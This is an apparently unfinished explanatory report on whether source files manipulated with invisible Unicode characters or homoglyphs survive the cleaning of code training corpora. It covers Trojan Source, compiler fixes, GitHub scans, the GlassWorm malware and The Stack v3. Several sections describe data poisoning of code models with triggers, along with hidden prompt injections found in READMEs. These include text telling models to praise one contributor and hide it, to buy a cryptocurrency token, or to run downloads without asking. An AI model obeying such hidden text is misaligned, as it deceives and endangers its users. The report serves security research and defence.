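# Invisible Unicode characters in code training data: do manipulated source files survive corpus cleaning?

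## What are invisible characters, and how is a code training corpus made?

An invisible character is part of a text but normally shows nothing on screen. Unicode, the standard nearly all modern software uses to represent writing, contains many of them, and most have an ordinary use, such as marking where a Thai sentence may break across two lines. They can also appear in source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into a working program. A person who opens such a file sees nothing unusual, but the compiler still processes every character. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson used this difference to write programs that look harmless to a reviewer but behave differently when they run.

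Programmers keep much of their code in public repositories, which also supply training data for code models, the language models that write and edit programs. A manipulated file is a source file in which someone has placed invisible characters, or letters that look like other letters, to mislead a reader or hide content. If such files are in public repositories, they could end up in training data. Whether they do, and whether it matters, depends on how computers store text and how people assemble training data.

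### How a computer stores text

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode gives each character a number, its code point, usually written in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+". The Latin capital A, for example, is U+0041. *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard maintained by the non-profit Unicode Consortium, gives the total number of code points as 1,114,112, most of them still unassigned. Version 18.0, introduced in September in the Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026), brought the number of characters to 172,808. To preserve the meaning of old texts, the Consortium never removes an assigned character or gives its number to another, even if the character causes trouble.

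The font determines how a code point looks on screen. Several code points can combine into one shape, and some have no visible shape.

Software saves code points in a file as bytes, usually using an encoding called UTF-8. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) cites a July 2024 count in which 98.3% of websites used it. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character. The unaccented letters, digits and punctuation that make up most code take one byte each, a pound sign takes two, a euro sign three and a typical emoji four. Invisible characters are stored the same way, so a zero-width space takes three bytes even though it shows nothing on screen. Two files can therefore look identical but have different lengths, and a program that compares them byte by byte will find the difference.

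In memory, Unicode text follows what the standard calls logical order, which is roughly the order in which someone would type it. English is displayed in the same order, from left to right. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so the first letter in storage appears furthest to the right. Numbers and English names inside a Hebrew sentence still run from left to right, so a single line may change direction several times.

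Software determines the order in which to display characters with the Bidirectional Algorithm, which the Unicode Consortium (2025) specifies in an annex to the standard. Every character has a built-in directional type. Letters have a strong direction, digits have a weak one, and a space takes its direction from neighbouring characters. The algorithm uses these types to compute where each character goes on the line. It rearranges only what appears on screen, so a compiler still reads the characters in their stored order.

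This can cause confusion even when no one intends it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives the example of a line of code that prints an error message. If the message and a neighbouring variable name are translated into Hebrew and the line is displayed as plain text, the message appears to split in two, and the items after it appear in the wrong order. The program still works, but the displayed line no longer shows its real structure.

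### Four kinds of character and what they are for

The built-in directions usually produce a readable line. For cases where they don't, Unicode has a dozen bidirectional controls, invisible characters that change the direction in which nearby text appears. The mildest, the right-to-left mark, acts like an invisible Hebrew letter. Other controls enclose a stretch of text, such as an English quotation inside an Arabic sentence, and the newer "isolates" also keep that stretch from affecting the order of the text around it. Overrides are the strongest controls and force everything in their scope to run one way, whatever its natural direction. The Unicode Consortium mentions a narrow legitimate use for them, a part number that mixes English letters, digits and Hebrew letters and has to run from right to left. It advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible because of security concerns.

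According to the standard, these controls should affect only how text is displayed, and software that compares or parses text should ignore them. A compiler or data-cleaning script ignores them only if its programmers thought to make it do so.

Zero-width characters mostly control how adjacent letters join or separate. Thai and Khmer put no visible spaces between words, so a writer can insert a zero-width space to show where a line may break. In Persian, which uses the Arabic script, letters normally join as in handwriting, but some spellings require two adjacent letters to stay unjoined without a gap between them. The zero-width non-joiner does this, and the Iranian national standard calls it a "pseudo space". Its counterpart, the zero-width joiner, marks characters that should connect more closely, and it also appears in emoji. According to Di Cristofaro's breakdown, the single emoji of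 two women kissing consists of eight code points, four of them invisible.

Deleting all of these characters could alter legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* recommends that search functions and spell-checkers ignore the joiners when matching text, but it warns against doing this in every case, because the joiners can mark differences in spelling in several scripts of India. Some invisible characters also get into files unintentionally. Software that converts text from another encoding may leave a byte order mark at the start of a file, which shares its code point with an old zero-width character.

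A variation selector follows another character and selects one of that character's shapes. Mongolian text needs variation selectors for some letters, and Chinese and Japanese text needs them for variant forms of ideographs. In emoji, a variation selector determines whether a heart appears as a plain black symbol or a coloured picture. Variation selectors only work in combinations on three lists that the Unicode Consortium maintains or registers. In any other combination, a variation selector has no effect, and software has generally displayed nothing for it.

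That silence turned out to be a weakness. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) reported in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* on proposals in outside specifications to use variation selectors for a different purpose, adding invisible metadata to plain text. They wanted software to show a misplaced variation selector as a missing character, the way it shows a symbol that the font lacks. The Unicode Consortium moved in this direction in Version 18.0. It now recommends that software make non-conformant uses visible, citing research in which sequences of variation selectors were used to attack AI applications. This will help people who view text in updated software, but it doesn't change existing files or help a script that processes millions of files without displaying them.

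Unlike invisible characters, homoglyphs can be seen. A homoglyph looks the same as another character but has a different code point. The standard example is the letter "o" in Latin, Cyrillic and Greek. The Unicode Consortium gave the three letters separate code points because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them. Merging lookalikes would also have broken ordinary text operations such as converting to lower case. For example, Unicode has three capital letters that look like the same barred D, but each has a different lowercase form.

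The Cyrillic "o" has a legitimate use in writing Russian, but programmers can confuse it with the Latin "o" by accident. The Unicode Consortium describes a programmer who wants to name part of a program with the abbreviation HTTP followed by the Russian word for "response", which begins with a letter that looks like a Latin O. The programmer types that letter before noticing that the keyboard is still set to Latin. The name looks right, but the compiler rejects every later, correctly typed mention of it, and the programmer can't see the difference on the screen.

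Source code often contains text in languages that use these characters. *The Stack*, a large open collection of source code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, contains comments in Arabic, Persian, Urdu, Russian and Greek. The DropTimes' *GitHub Releases Dataset for Multilingual Developer Content* reports that GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, published a dataset in June 2026 to help researchers find repositories with non-English text, and that it covers more than 40 million of them. This figure doesn't measure how common invisible characters are, because some languages, such as French and German, don't need them. But this much non-English text makes a blanket ban on invisible characters hard to defend. The Unicode Consortium argues against forbidding directional characters in source code and prefers tools that remove the spurious ones and add those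 the text needs.

### From repository to model

A code corpus is a collection of source files assembled to train language models. Developers of commercial models seldom publish theirs. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, is open, and its documentation lets readers trace a file from a repository to the start of training.

1. **Collection.** Hugging Face downloaded one copy of the main branch of each of 224 million GitHub repositories and finished in August 2025. The result is a snapshot corpus, with one version of each repository; a history corpus would hold many past versions of the files.
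2. **Decoding.** Software converts the bytes of each file into UTF-8 text. Where a file does not decode as UTF-8, a detection program guesses the encoding.
3. **Deduplication.** Programmers copy each other's code all the time, so the builders of a corpus use near-deduplication, which groups files whose text largely overlaps and keeps one from each group. Kocetkov and colleagues (2023), in *The Stack*, found that this step made their models significantly better in every experiment.
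4. **Filtering.** A quality filter is a rule or model that drops files judged unsuitable for training. One rule in The Stack v3, as Hugging Face describes it, drops most files in which less than a quarter of the characters are alphabetic.
5. **Tokenisation.** A tokeniser turns the remaining text into the numbered units that a language model reads. Some developers first apply Unicode normalisation, a standard procedure that converts equivalent character sequences to one form.
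6. **Training.** The model repeatedly predicts the next unit in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct unit more likely.

Hugging Face also excludes files with non-permissive licences and replaces personal details, such as email addresses and passwords, with placeholders.

The full corpus contains 113.7 terabytes of code, but the version for training contains only 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion of the numbered units called tokens. Hugging Face publishes both. The full version keeps all the near-duplicates and has no quality filters applied, so that other teams can apply their own rules. This makes it hard to generalize about what "cleaning" removes, because two models that draw on the same crawl may have been trained on quite different selections of it.

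### Poisoned data, and three separate questions

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be general, such as a tendency to write insecure code, or it may stay dormant until the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. A code model poisoned with a trigger would write normal programs for almost everyone and bad ones for a user whose file happens to contain the pattern.

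A manipulated file is not always an attempt to poison training data. Someone who hides instructions in a public software package probably wants to fool its reviewers or infect the computers of people who install it, and may not have thought about language models at all. If a crawler then copies the package into a corpus, the file might still influence a model without anyone having intended it.

So the question of whether manipulated files are a danger to code models breaks up into three, and each needs its own evidence.

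The rules of collection show which files a crawler could have picked up, but only a search of the corpus can show that a particular file is there. Counting invisible characters can't confirm that a manipulated file is present, since a Persian comment and a hidden message may contain the same ones.

A manipulated source file can survive cleaning without its unusual characters. A filter may drop the whole file for an unrelated reason, such as very long lines. Or the file may stay while a later step changes or deletes the characters that made it deceptive, in which case the model reads fairly ordinary code. To find out what happens, someone has to examine each step of a given pipeline, or run files through it and compare the output with the input.

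A few manipulated files among trillions of tokens may have no effect on a model, and only experiments on trained models can show whether it learns anything harmful from them. In these experiments, researchers usually mix planted files straight into the training data, so they can measure what a model learns from the files but not whether the files would have got past the crawler, the deduplication and the filters.

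## What did Trojan Source show, and how was it answered?

Boucher and Anderson, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, made Trojan Source public on 1 November 2021. A later version appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. They showed that bidirectional control characters can make source code display in a different order from the one in which it is stored. A reviewer can therefore see one valid program while the compiler reads another that does something different.

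Controls scattered at random through a file would usually just break it, because most languages reject them in the middle of code. But most languages allow almost any text inside comments, which the compiler skips, and strings, which the program handles as data. For the compiler, a comment or string has a definite end. Red Hat, a software company whose engineers work on the GCC compiler, explains that the Bidirectional Algorithm works on lines and paragraphs and ignores where comments and strings end. A control inside a comment can therefore change where the neighbouring code appears on screen.

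Boucher and Anderson described three effects. In an early return, an instruction that ends a function looks like part of a comment but still runs, so the rest of the function doesn't. In their Python example, a function appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100, but it ends before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100. In commenting-out, code that looks active, such as a check that the user is an administrator, is inside a comment. In a stretched string, text that seems to come after a string is part of it, so a comparison between two apparently equal strings fails.

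Trojan Source describes an attacker who wants to get harmful logic into someone else's software. The attacker may propose changes to the software itself or to a package it depends on, or may post sample code where programmers are likely to copy it. Posting sample code works because bidirectional controls survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the compiler in any of these cases, and it works correctly throughout.

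### What the tests covered

The 2021 announcement listed eight languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The published paper adds SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. For each of the twelve, Boucher and Anderson wrote a small program whose source code, as displayed on screen, should print nothing. When run, each program printed "You are an admin."

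Commenting-out fitted the usual style of all twelve languages, but an early return fitted only Python, SQL, assembly and Solidity. In the other eight, it left an odd-looking comment that might make a reviewer suspicious. Only Solidity's compiler already had any defence. It rejected overrides and an older group of controls but accepted the newer isolates, which were enough for the attack. The researchers got the same results when they repeated their experiments with a Chinese and an Israeli text standard, so the problem isn't limited to UTF-8.

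Boucher and Anderson showed that compilers accepted such files, but they reported no experiment testing whether human reviewers would miss the changes. They checked how the programs appeared in common editors and on three code hosts. In October 2021, GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab all displayed the misleading version in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, as did Visual Studio Code. Vim, on Mac and Linux, showed the control characters as code point numbers, which made the manipulation visible.

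Many editors also show comments in a different colour from code, which could warn a reviewer. Boucher and Anderson found that the colouring varied with the editor and the attack, and they expected most developers not to notice it. The software engineer Russ Cox disagreed in *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021), a blog post from the day of the announcement. He wrote that any editor that colours comments would reveal the paper's examples, but neither side had data on actual reviewers.

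Boucher and Anderson tested homoglyphs in a separate experiment. They defined two functions whose names looked identical, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic letter of the same shape. A reviewer would think the program called the first function when it actually called the second. This worked in ten of the twelve languages, all but assembly and Solidity, though not with every compiler. GCC rejected the C and C++ versions, but Apple's compiler accepted them. Rust's compiler built the program but warned that the name contained confusable letters from different scripts.

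Attacks that put invisible characters in function names mostly failed. The aim was again to have two names that look alike but count as different, and nearly every compiler stopped with an error. The exceptions were Apple's compiler, which gave a warning, and the tools for SQL and shell scripts. This result applies only to names, and an invisible character inside a string can still make two identical-looking strings unequal. After the paper came out, open-source contributors pointed out that an invisible character could also keep a comment from ending where it appears to end, and the researchers demonstrated this in Rust.

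### The disclosure

Before publishing, Boucher and Anderson contacted nineteen companies and organisations that maintained affected compilers, editors and code hosts. They sent the first reports on 25 July 2021 and set a 99-day embargo so that recipients could prepare fixes in private. All nineteen confirmed they had received the report, and nine eventually committed to a patch.

Several recipients immediately closed the report as no threat. According to Boucher and Anderson, this tended to happen because the problem didn't resemble a familiar type of vulnerability, and reports worked best when they named a specific product at risk. Eleven of the organisations ran programmes that pay for vulnerability reports, and five of those paid, on average about $2,250. Two recipients experimented with the technique in public before the embargo ended.

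On 18 October MITRE, an organisation that assigns numbers in the public vulnerability catalogue CVE, issued CVE-2021-42574 for the bidirectional attack and CVE-2021-42694 for the homoglyph attack. The supplier of a faulty product normally issues its CVE number, but MITRE issued both of these against the Unicode specification itself. That choice was debatable because, according to the catalogue entry for the bidirectional attack, which appears in Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, the specification already lets applications adjust how they display program text to avoid misleading reordering.

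The same report went to many organisations at once, which made it a useful natural experiment. A follow-up paper, *Talking Trojan* (2022), compared how firms and nonprofits responded, and how firms that handled reports themselves differed from those that outsourced the work. A 2022 post of the same name on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security blog, identifies one weakness, a "potentially dangerous misalignment of incentives" between commercial bounty programmes and the platforms that coordinate disclosure among many suppliers.

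### Compilers or editors?

Nearly everyone who wrote about the fix agreed that compilers were not malfunctioning. They disagreed about whether compilers should do something anyway.

Rust's developers responded most strictly. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) described the issue as "not a flaw in rustc", the Rust compiler. On the same day, the developers released version 1.56.1, which by default refuses to compile a file with these controls in its comments or strings. Programmers who legitimately need a control can write it as an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for the character.

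GCC's developers also held that this was not a compiler bug, but they added a warning in version 12 to mitigate it. The warning is on by default and appears when a comment or string ends with a bidirectional control still open. A stricter setting reports every bidirectional control. Neither setting stops GCC from building the program. According to Red Hat's account of the work, the first warnings were hard to understand in testing because they quoted the offending line, and the controls scrambled the quotation too. GCC now prints the code points in such warnings as visible numbers.

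The LLVM Project, which develops the rival compiler Clang, put its checks in clang-tidy, a separate linter (a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code). The project's *New passes in clang-tidy to detect (some) Trojan Source* (2022) calls the problem "more of a display issue" and describes three new checks. Putting them in Clang itself would have slowed down every compilation, but keeping them separate means that anyone who doesn't run clang-tidy gets no warning.

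Boucher and Anderson report that the Java team declared Trojan Source a matter for code editors, not for the language. Ruby's developers leaned the same way at a meeting in November 2021. They made no final decision, but thought that editors and similar tools should primarily deal with it by making the characters visible (Dürst, 2021, *How to deal with Trojan Source vulnerability*).

Cox made the fullest case against compiler fixes. He thought the attack was not new, since programmers had posted similar examples for Go, Rust, C++ and Ruby between 2017 and 2020. He also thought it was not especially threatening, since anyone who can get changes into a program has subtler ways to hide them. His main objection was that compiler fixes do not cover other programs that act on the contents of text files, such as build tools and configuration readers. Rust's fix, for instance, seemed to leave out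 Cargo.toml, the file in which a Rust project lists its settings and dependencies. Most teams use one review tool and a few editors, so making suspicious characters visible there would take much less work.

Boucher and Anderson replied to this general position in the published paper. They accepted that the problem is, strictly speaking, one for programming languages to solve, but thought that a check in the compiler protects the most people. There is a precedent for warning about legal but dangerous code, since many C compilers already warn by default about a notoriously unsafe function for reading input.

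I don't think either location can be sufficient by itself, and later events bear out both sides' worries.

Cox was right about Cargo.toml, which was not covered for more than four years. In 2025, the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, found that review tools had gaps too.

curl contributor James Fuller proposed a large cleanup of some scripts in which, as a demonstration, he had replaced one letter in a web address with a lookalike. No human reviewer or automated check noticed, according to curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). GitHub's comparison page marked the line as changed, but the old and new versions looked the same. Gitea, another code-hosting system, highlighted the character in a similar test. This was one demonstration in one project, but it comes closer to a test of real reviewers than anything in the Trojan Source paper.

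### Protections in force in 2026

Most of the defences from 2021 and 2022 are still in place. Rust's compiler still rejects bidirectional controls by default, according to its documentation, *TEXT_DIRECTION_CODEPOINT_IN_COMMENT*. In May 2026, *feat(lints): Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints* (Lo, 2026) extended the same rule to Cargo's settings files. Version 22 of clang-tidy still checks for misleading bidirectional text. Dart, which was not among the twelve languages, has a similar check in its analyser, described in *text_direction_code_point_in_comment*.

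Java still lacks a compiler warning for suspicious bidirectional control characters. Lahoda, a Java developer, requested one in *javac could produce a warning for suspicious uses of bi-directional Unicode control*, but the request was still unresolved in February 2026. Homoglyphs are harder for compilers to handle than bidirectional controls. Red Hat's engineers built a trial homoglyph warning for GCC but left it out of version 12 because they couldn't agree on when it should appear. Many single-letter names have lookalikes, so a strict rule would flag a lot of ordinary code.

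New protections also don't help people who use old software. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists the Rust compiler in its "bullseye" release as vulnerable and those in later releases as fixed.

Code hosts mostly rely on warnings. GitHub introduced a banner for files with bidirectional text and told users they could ignore it if the characters were intentional (*Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021). In May 2025 it added a warning for hidden Unicode text, which it said could cause code to be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025). That warning was in place when curl described its test, but it didn't help because a homoglyph isn't hidden. GitHub told curl it was working on a fix. Atlassian, which makes Bitbucket, highlights bidirectional characters and explains the risk when a user hovers over them. The editor Visual Studio Code highlights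 hidden characters by default.

The curl developers added their own automated check without waiting for GitHub. It fails if any file in the repository contains a non-ASCII character that they haven't specifically allowed. ASCII covers only the basic English letters, digits and symbols. The check is practical for curl because nearly all its files are plain ASCII. A project with comments in Persian or Russian would need a much longer list of exceptions.

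### What the fixes mean for code corpora

Rust's check runs when someone compiles a file. GitHub's banner appears when someone opens the file on the website, and it doesn't alter the file. A crawler collecting files for a corpus copies a repository's stored contents without compiling them or showing them to a reviewer, so it can copy a file that Rust would refuse to compile.

The fixes may still reduce the number of manipulated files that a crawler finds. A programmer whose build fails has a reason to remove the controls or replace them with escape sequences, and a check like curl's can keep such a file from entering the project. But both depend on someone maintaining the code with up-to-date tools. A project abandoned in 2019 may never be compiled again, in which case its files will stay as they were.

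Some manipulated files are public because of the research. Boucher and Anderson put their test programs on GitHub for others to study, and developers of detection tools need test examples. A corpus could pick up such a file without an attacker planting it. GitHub and the Rust project searched existing public code during the embargo and found very little that looked like an attack.

It isn't obvious what a model would learn from a Trojan Source file. A language model, like a compiler, receives text in stored order, so the reordered display that deceives a reviewer doesn't affect it. If the directional controls reach the model, it receives the real sequence of code and comments with these unusual characters in between. The characters can still cause harm. Trojan Source grew out of earlier work in which Boucher and Anderson used directional controls and homoglyphs to disrupt machine translation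 and toxic-content filters. Those attacks altered the input to already trained systems, so they don't show what the same characters would do in training data.

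## How often do these characters appear in public repositories?

Invisible characters are rare in the public repositories that researchers have searched, and most of those they found had an innocent explanation. But the searches were narrow. In 2021 GitHub looked only for bidirectional controls, and a large study in November 2026 looked only at READMEs, the introductory documents in repositories. Neither could have found the invisible characters that a malicious campaign called GlassWorm put into at least 151 GitHub repositories in March 2026.

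### GitHub's scan of a billion commits

Before publishing Trojan Source, Boucher and Anderson checked whether anyone was already using the technique. They wrote a search pattern for comments and strings in which a bidirectional control opens but never closes, since an unclosed control can reorder the code around it. GitHub ran the pattern on its database and gave them the results.

The scan covered every public commit (a saved set of changes to a repository) that contained source code and reached GitHub between January and mid-October 2021. It left out markup languages such as HTML. Of more than 1 billion commits, 7,444 matched, or about seven in a million. These led to 2,096 different files that were still public in October 2021. There can be fewer files than commits because several commits can change the same file and owners sometimes delete files.

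Boucher and Anderson classed 98.8% of the results as false positives. These included file paths that began with a directional character, badly formed strings in right-to-left languages, and message templates prepared for translation that contained controls. The researchers suspected that most of these came from programming tools that insert a control to force a direction and don't close it properly.

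That leaves 1.2%, but it isn't clear what this is a percentage of. If Boucher and Anderson meant commits, 1.2% of 7,444 is about 89, or roughly one in 11 million of the commits scanned. If they meant files, 1.2% of 2,096 is about 25, which can't be converted to a rate because they don't give the number of files in the billion commits.

Even 25 may be too high a count of attacks. The 1.2% consisted of code that used techniques similar to Trojan Source. Boucher and Anderson's examples are mostly harmless or ambiguous, and none is a hidden change to someone else's software. One was in Slither, a tool that checks Ethereum programs for security problems, whose developers had included a sample to show why it looks for right-to-left overrides. In several JavaScript files, bidirectional controls helped make the code hard to read. Programmers sometimes obscure their code to protect it from copying.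 Some projects generated deceptive file names, an older trick that makes a program look like a document. Two results were the public experiments by recipients of the embargoed report.

The 98.8% figure is the share of matches that were harmless. Harmless code rarely matches the pattern; about 7,355 harmless commits out of a billion did, which is less than one in 100,000. Boucher and Anderson similarly warn against concluding that a check in a compiler or on a code host would raise many false alarms. Most projects would hardly ever see one. Someone searching a huge collection of code, however, would have to look through about 82 harmless matches for each interesting one.

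The scan also had two large gaps. Its pattern ignored homoglyphs, zero-width characters and variation selectors, so the result doesn't measure how common those were. The scan also covered only commits from 2021, so it would have missed a file uploaded in 2018 and unchanged since.

Contributors to the Rust project scanned every package version submitted to crates.io, the public registry for Rust packages, and found no evidence of exploitation. This is reassuring about Rust packages up to 2021, but it doesn't give a rate, because Boucher and Anderson, who report the result, don't say how many packages there were. Finding nothing in a million packages would be much stronger evidence of rarity than finding nothing in a thousand.

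### Hidden text in two million READMEs

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) instead looked for text on GitHub that people can't see but that AI agents receive and might follow. Such text can be a prompt injection attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. It can also be a project's harmless note to AI tools.

In June 2026, researchers fetched the READMEs of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories and found hidden text in 102,355 of them, or 5.1%. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which GitHub does not display. Other README authors had hidden text with web styling or by colouring mathematical formulas white.

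Invisible Unicode appeared in 1,777 of the two million READMEs, or 0.09%. The detector looked for zero-width characters, bidirectional overrides and variation selectors, among others, as well as tag characters, which can spell out English text invisibly. It found 1,797 separate regions. The researchers used a language model to sort the other hidden text, but they decoded and read all 1,797 of these regions themselves because a model can't easily judge a message encoded in invisible characters.

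Almost all of the characters were legitimate. Many were parts of emoji, including flags, or the non-joiners that Persian spelling requires. Others came in with copied and pasted text. Some encoded hidden messages, but these were mostly demonstrations in repositories about AI security. The researchers also found copies of one well-known jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Software that automatically builds lists of popular projects had copied it from the projects' descriptions into READMEs whose owners probably didn't know it was there.

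Only one of the 1,797 regions contained an instruction to an AI agent that might read the README. It told language models to praise every commit by a particular contributor and keep the instruction secret. Nakibly and Babo classified it as "content override", text that steers what an agent writes. They didn't count it as an attack because they reserved that label for text that tries to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests.

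The study's main count for READMEs is much larger, but it mostly covers other kinds of hidden text. Nakibly and Babo manually confirmed 107 repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI agents. Of these, 105 used HTML comments, one used web styling, and one used invisible Unicode. Eighty were content overrides, and 23 were defensive, such as instructions to leave part of a document alone. The other four were attacks, none of which used invisible Unicode. They contained only two distinct texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One was an instruction for language models to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long series of downloads and training runs without asking the user first.

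Popular repositories might be unusual, so the researchers also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created during one week in October 2026, regardless of stars. They reviewed 587 cases of invisible Unicode and found no injected instructions. If they counted cases the same way in both scans, invisible characters were between two and three times as common in the new READMEs as in the popular ones, though this could be because the new READMEs contain more emoji.

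Nakibly and Babo conclude that invisible Unicode plays a negligible role in hidden text for AI agents, despite the attention it has received. Their evidence supports this for READMEs. They also scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, but only for HTML comments, so that scan doesn't show how often invisible characters appear there.

The conclusion should not be applied to source code, because READMEs are documents and the detector skipped even the code samples in them. There is also reason to expect source files to differ. People who hide text in READMEs favour HTML comments because GitHub never displays them and they attract no suspicion. A comment in a source file is visible to anyone who opens the file, so it doesn't offer the same easy way to hide something.

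### GlassWorm

The clearest evidence of malicious invisible characters in source files comes from GlassWorm. MITRE ATT&CK's *GlassWorm* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it as a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It steals programmers' login details for code hosts and package registries, and the attackers then add malicious code to the projects those programmers control. Anyone who installs an infected project may lose their login details too. According to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*, it also tries to steal money through 49 cryptocurrency add-ons.

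In the versions with invisible characters, the attackers encode a malicious program in a string that looks empty, and a short piece of visible code decodes and runs it. Unlike Trojan Source, this doesn't change the order of anything on screen.

Security companies date the start of the campaign differently. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026), an article for the company Aikido, starts with malicious packages that Aikido found in March 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The company Koi first exposed GlassWorm in October 2025, when it found infected extensions (add-ons for code editors) on Open VSX, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's extension marketplace. Techzine reported at the time that Koi considered this the first attack of its kind to use invisible characters. GlassWorm may have been the first worm to use them, but if Makari's dates are right, attackers had already used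 the technique at least seven months earlier.

Koi's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* (2026) divides the campaign into five waves, not all of which used invisible characters. The table combines these waves with Makari's earlier and additional dates.

| When | What the attackers infected | How they hid the code |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | npm packages | Invisible characters |
| October 2025 (wave 1) | Open VSX extensions | Invisible characters |
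| End of October 2025 | GitHub repositories | Invisible characters |
| November 2025 (wave 2) | More extensions | Invisible characters |
| November 2025 (wave 3) | Extensions, including some on Microsoft's marketplace | Compiled Rust programs |
| December 2025 (wave 4) | Extensions for Mac users | Encrypted JavaScript |
| March 2026 (wave 5) | GitHub repositories, npm packages and extensions | Invisible characters in some, other methods in the rest |

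In December 2025, Koi reported that the invisible characters were gone from GlassWorm. They returned three months later on a larger scale. So a link to GlassWorm doesn't by itself show that a file contains invisible characters. This also applies to the latest activity, two malicious colour themes for Visual Studio Code that the security company Socket linked to GlassWorm in October 2026. In *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, Boychenko (2026) reports thousands of installs for this group of extensions.

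In the fifth wave, the attackers infected GitHub repositories between 3 and 9 March 2026. Makari searched GitHub for the visible code that decodes the hidden program and found at least 151 repositories that contained it. The true number was higher, because the owners or GitHub had already deleted many infected repositories. Most of what is known about GlassWorm comes from companies that sell protection against this kind of attack, but anyone could have repeated Makari's search at the time using GitHub's ordinary code search.

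Some of these projects were fairly well known. Reworm had 1,460 stars, and another belonged to the organisation behind the coding tool OpenCode. The attackers placed the malicious code among realistic changes, such as small bug fixes or new version numbers, that matched each project's style. Koi thinks the attackers almost certainly used language models to write these changes. Makari is less sure, and suggests they may have reused older commits. Both argue mainly from the number of repositories, which does seem too large for someone to have written every change by hand.

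About 151 GitHub repositories in this wave have documented invisible characters, although OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* counts more than 433 infected projects by combining reports from three security companies. The reported attacks shared a cryptocurrency address and several servers, which is good evidence that one group was responsible. But the total includes more than 200 Python repositories in which the attackers used compressed and encoded text, which is visible but unreadable to anyone who opens the file. The rest are the 151 JavaScript repositories, 72 extensions and at least ten npm packages. OpenSourceMalware says the extensions used the same invisible characters, but it describes its own analysis of only one of them.

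The reports also disagree about the characters. Koi identifies them as variation selectors, both in the first wave and in March 2026. MITRE ATT&CK calls them private-use characters, which are code points that the Unicode Consortium leaves for others to define, and Makari uses the same term for the npm packages of March 2025. The two kinds of character are separate parts of Unicode, so either the attackers changed characters at some point or some reports use the term loosely.

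### Why the counts don't add up to a rate

GitHub's scan matched about seven commits per million, while Nakibly and Babo found invisible Unicode in almost 900 READMEs per million. The second rate is about 120 times the first, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more common invisible characters are in READMEs than in source code. GitHub's pattern ignored emoji and correctly written Persian, which account for many of the README results. The units also differ, since a single commit may change a hundred files or one line of one file.

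The GlassWorm count of 151 repositories can't be turned into a rate because there is no matching total to divide it by. Dividing it by the number of repositories in The Stack v3 would give about one in 1.5 million, but Hugging Face finished that download seven months before the attackers changed these repositories. The count also leaves out repositories that had already disappeared and any where someone else hid code in a different way.

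The dates also matter because malicious invisible characters can arrive in bursts. Harmless ones probably appear at a fairly steady pace, as people write in Persian or paste text from websites. In one week of March 2026, a single group infected more repositories than there were suspicious commits in GitHub's ten-month scan, whichever way one reads the 1.2%. An average over several years would hide such a burst, and a low count from 2021 is weak evidence about code collected in 2026.

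## Which repository files end up in training corpora?

A source file could enter The Stack v3 without anyone having used or reviewed it. Hugging Face downloaded nearly every text file it could find in 224 million GitHub repositories and excluded files mainly by size, format and licence. But the crawl ended on 7 August 2025, before GlassWorm's attacks on GitHub. Other corpora have different cutoff dates and rules, and the companies with the strongest models publish very little about theirs.

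### How Hugging Face collected The Stack v3

Hugging Face chose which repositories to download by combining a list from GH Archive, a record of public activity on GitHub, with one from a May 2025 copy of the index of Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. For each repository, the crawler took only the latest version of the default branch, which is normally what a visitor to the project's page sees. It skipped forks (users' copies of someone else's repository) with fewer than five stars.

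The star rule applies only to forks. Original projects need no stars, and the sample rows on Hugging Face include a one-file practice exercise with none. Some developers are stricter. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GitHub crawl limited to repositories with at least ten stars, which the developers treated as a sign that other people have adopted the code. Such a rule excludes many abandoned experiments, but popularity is weak evidence that a file is safe, since GlassWorm infected some fairly well-known projects.

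During the download, Hugging Face's crawler dropped files larger than 5 MB, symbolic links (pointers to other files) and binary files such as images and compiled programs. It treated any file containing a null byte (a byte with the value zero) as binary. The null-byte check is the only one of these rules that depends on which characters a file contains.

The repositories held 43.9 billion files. Hugging Face published only the names and locations of 28.3 billion of them. The crawler never captured the contents of 13.5 billion of these, mostly because they were binary or too large. The other 14.8 billion decoded as text, but the software couldn't identify a programming language. That leaves about 15.6 billion files with published contents, many of them identical copies that Hugging Face stores only once.

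Hugging Face excludes code under non-permissive licences. Its software looks for licence files and applies each one to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. It keeps code for which it finds no licence.

### What decoding keeps

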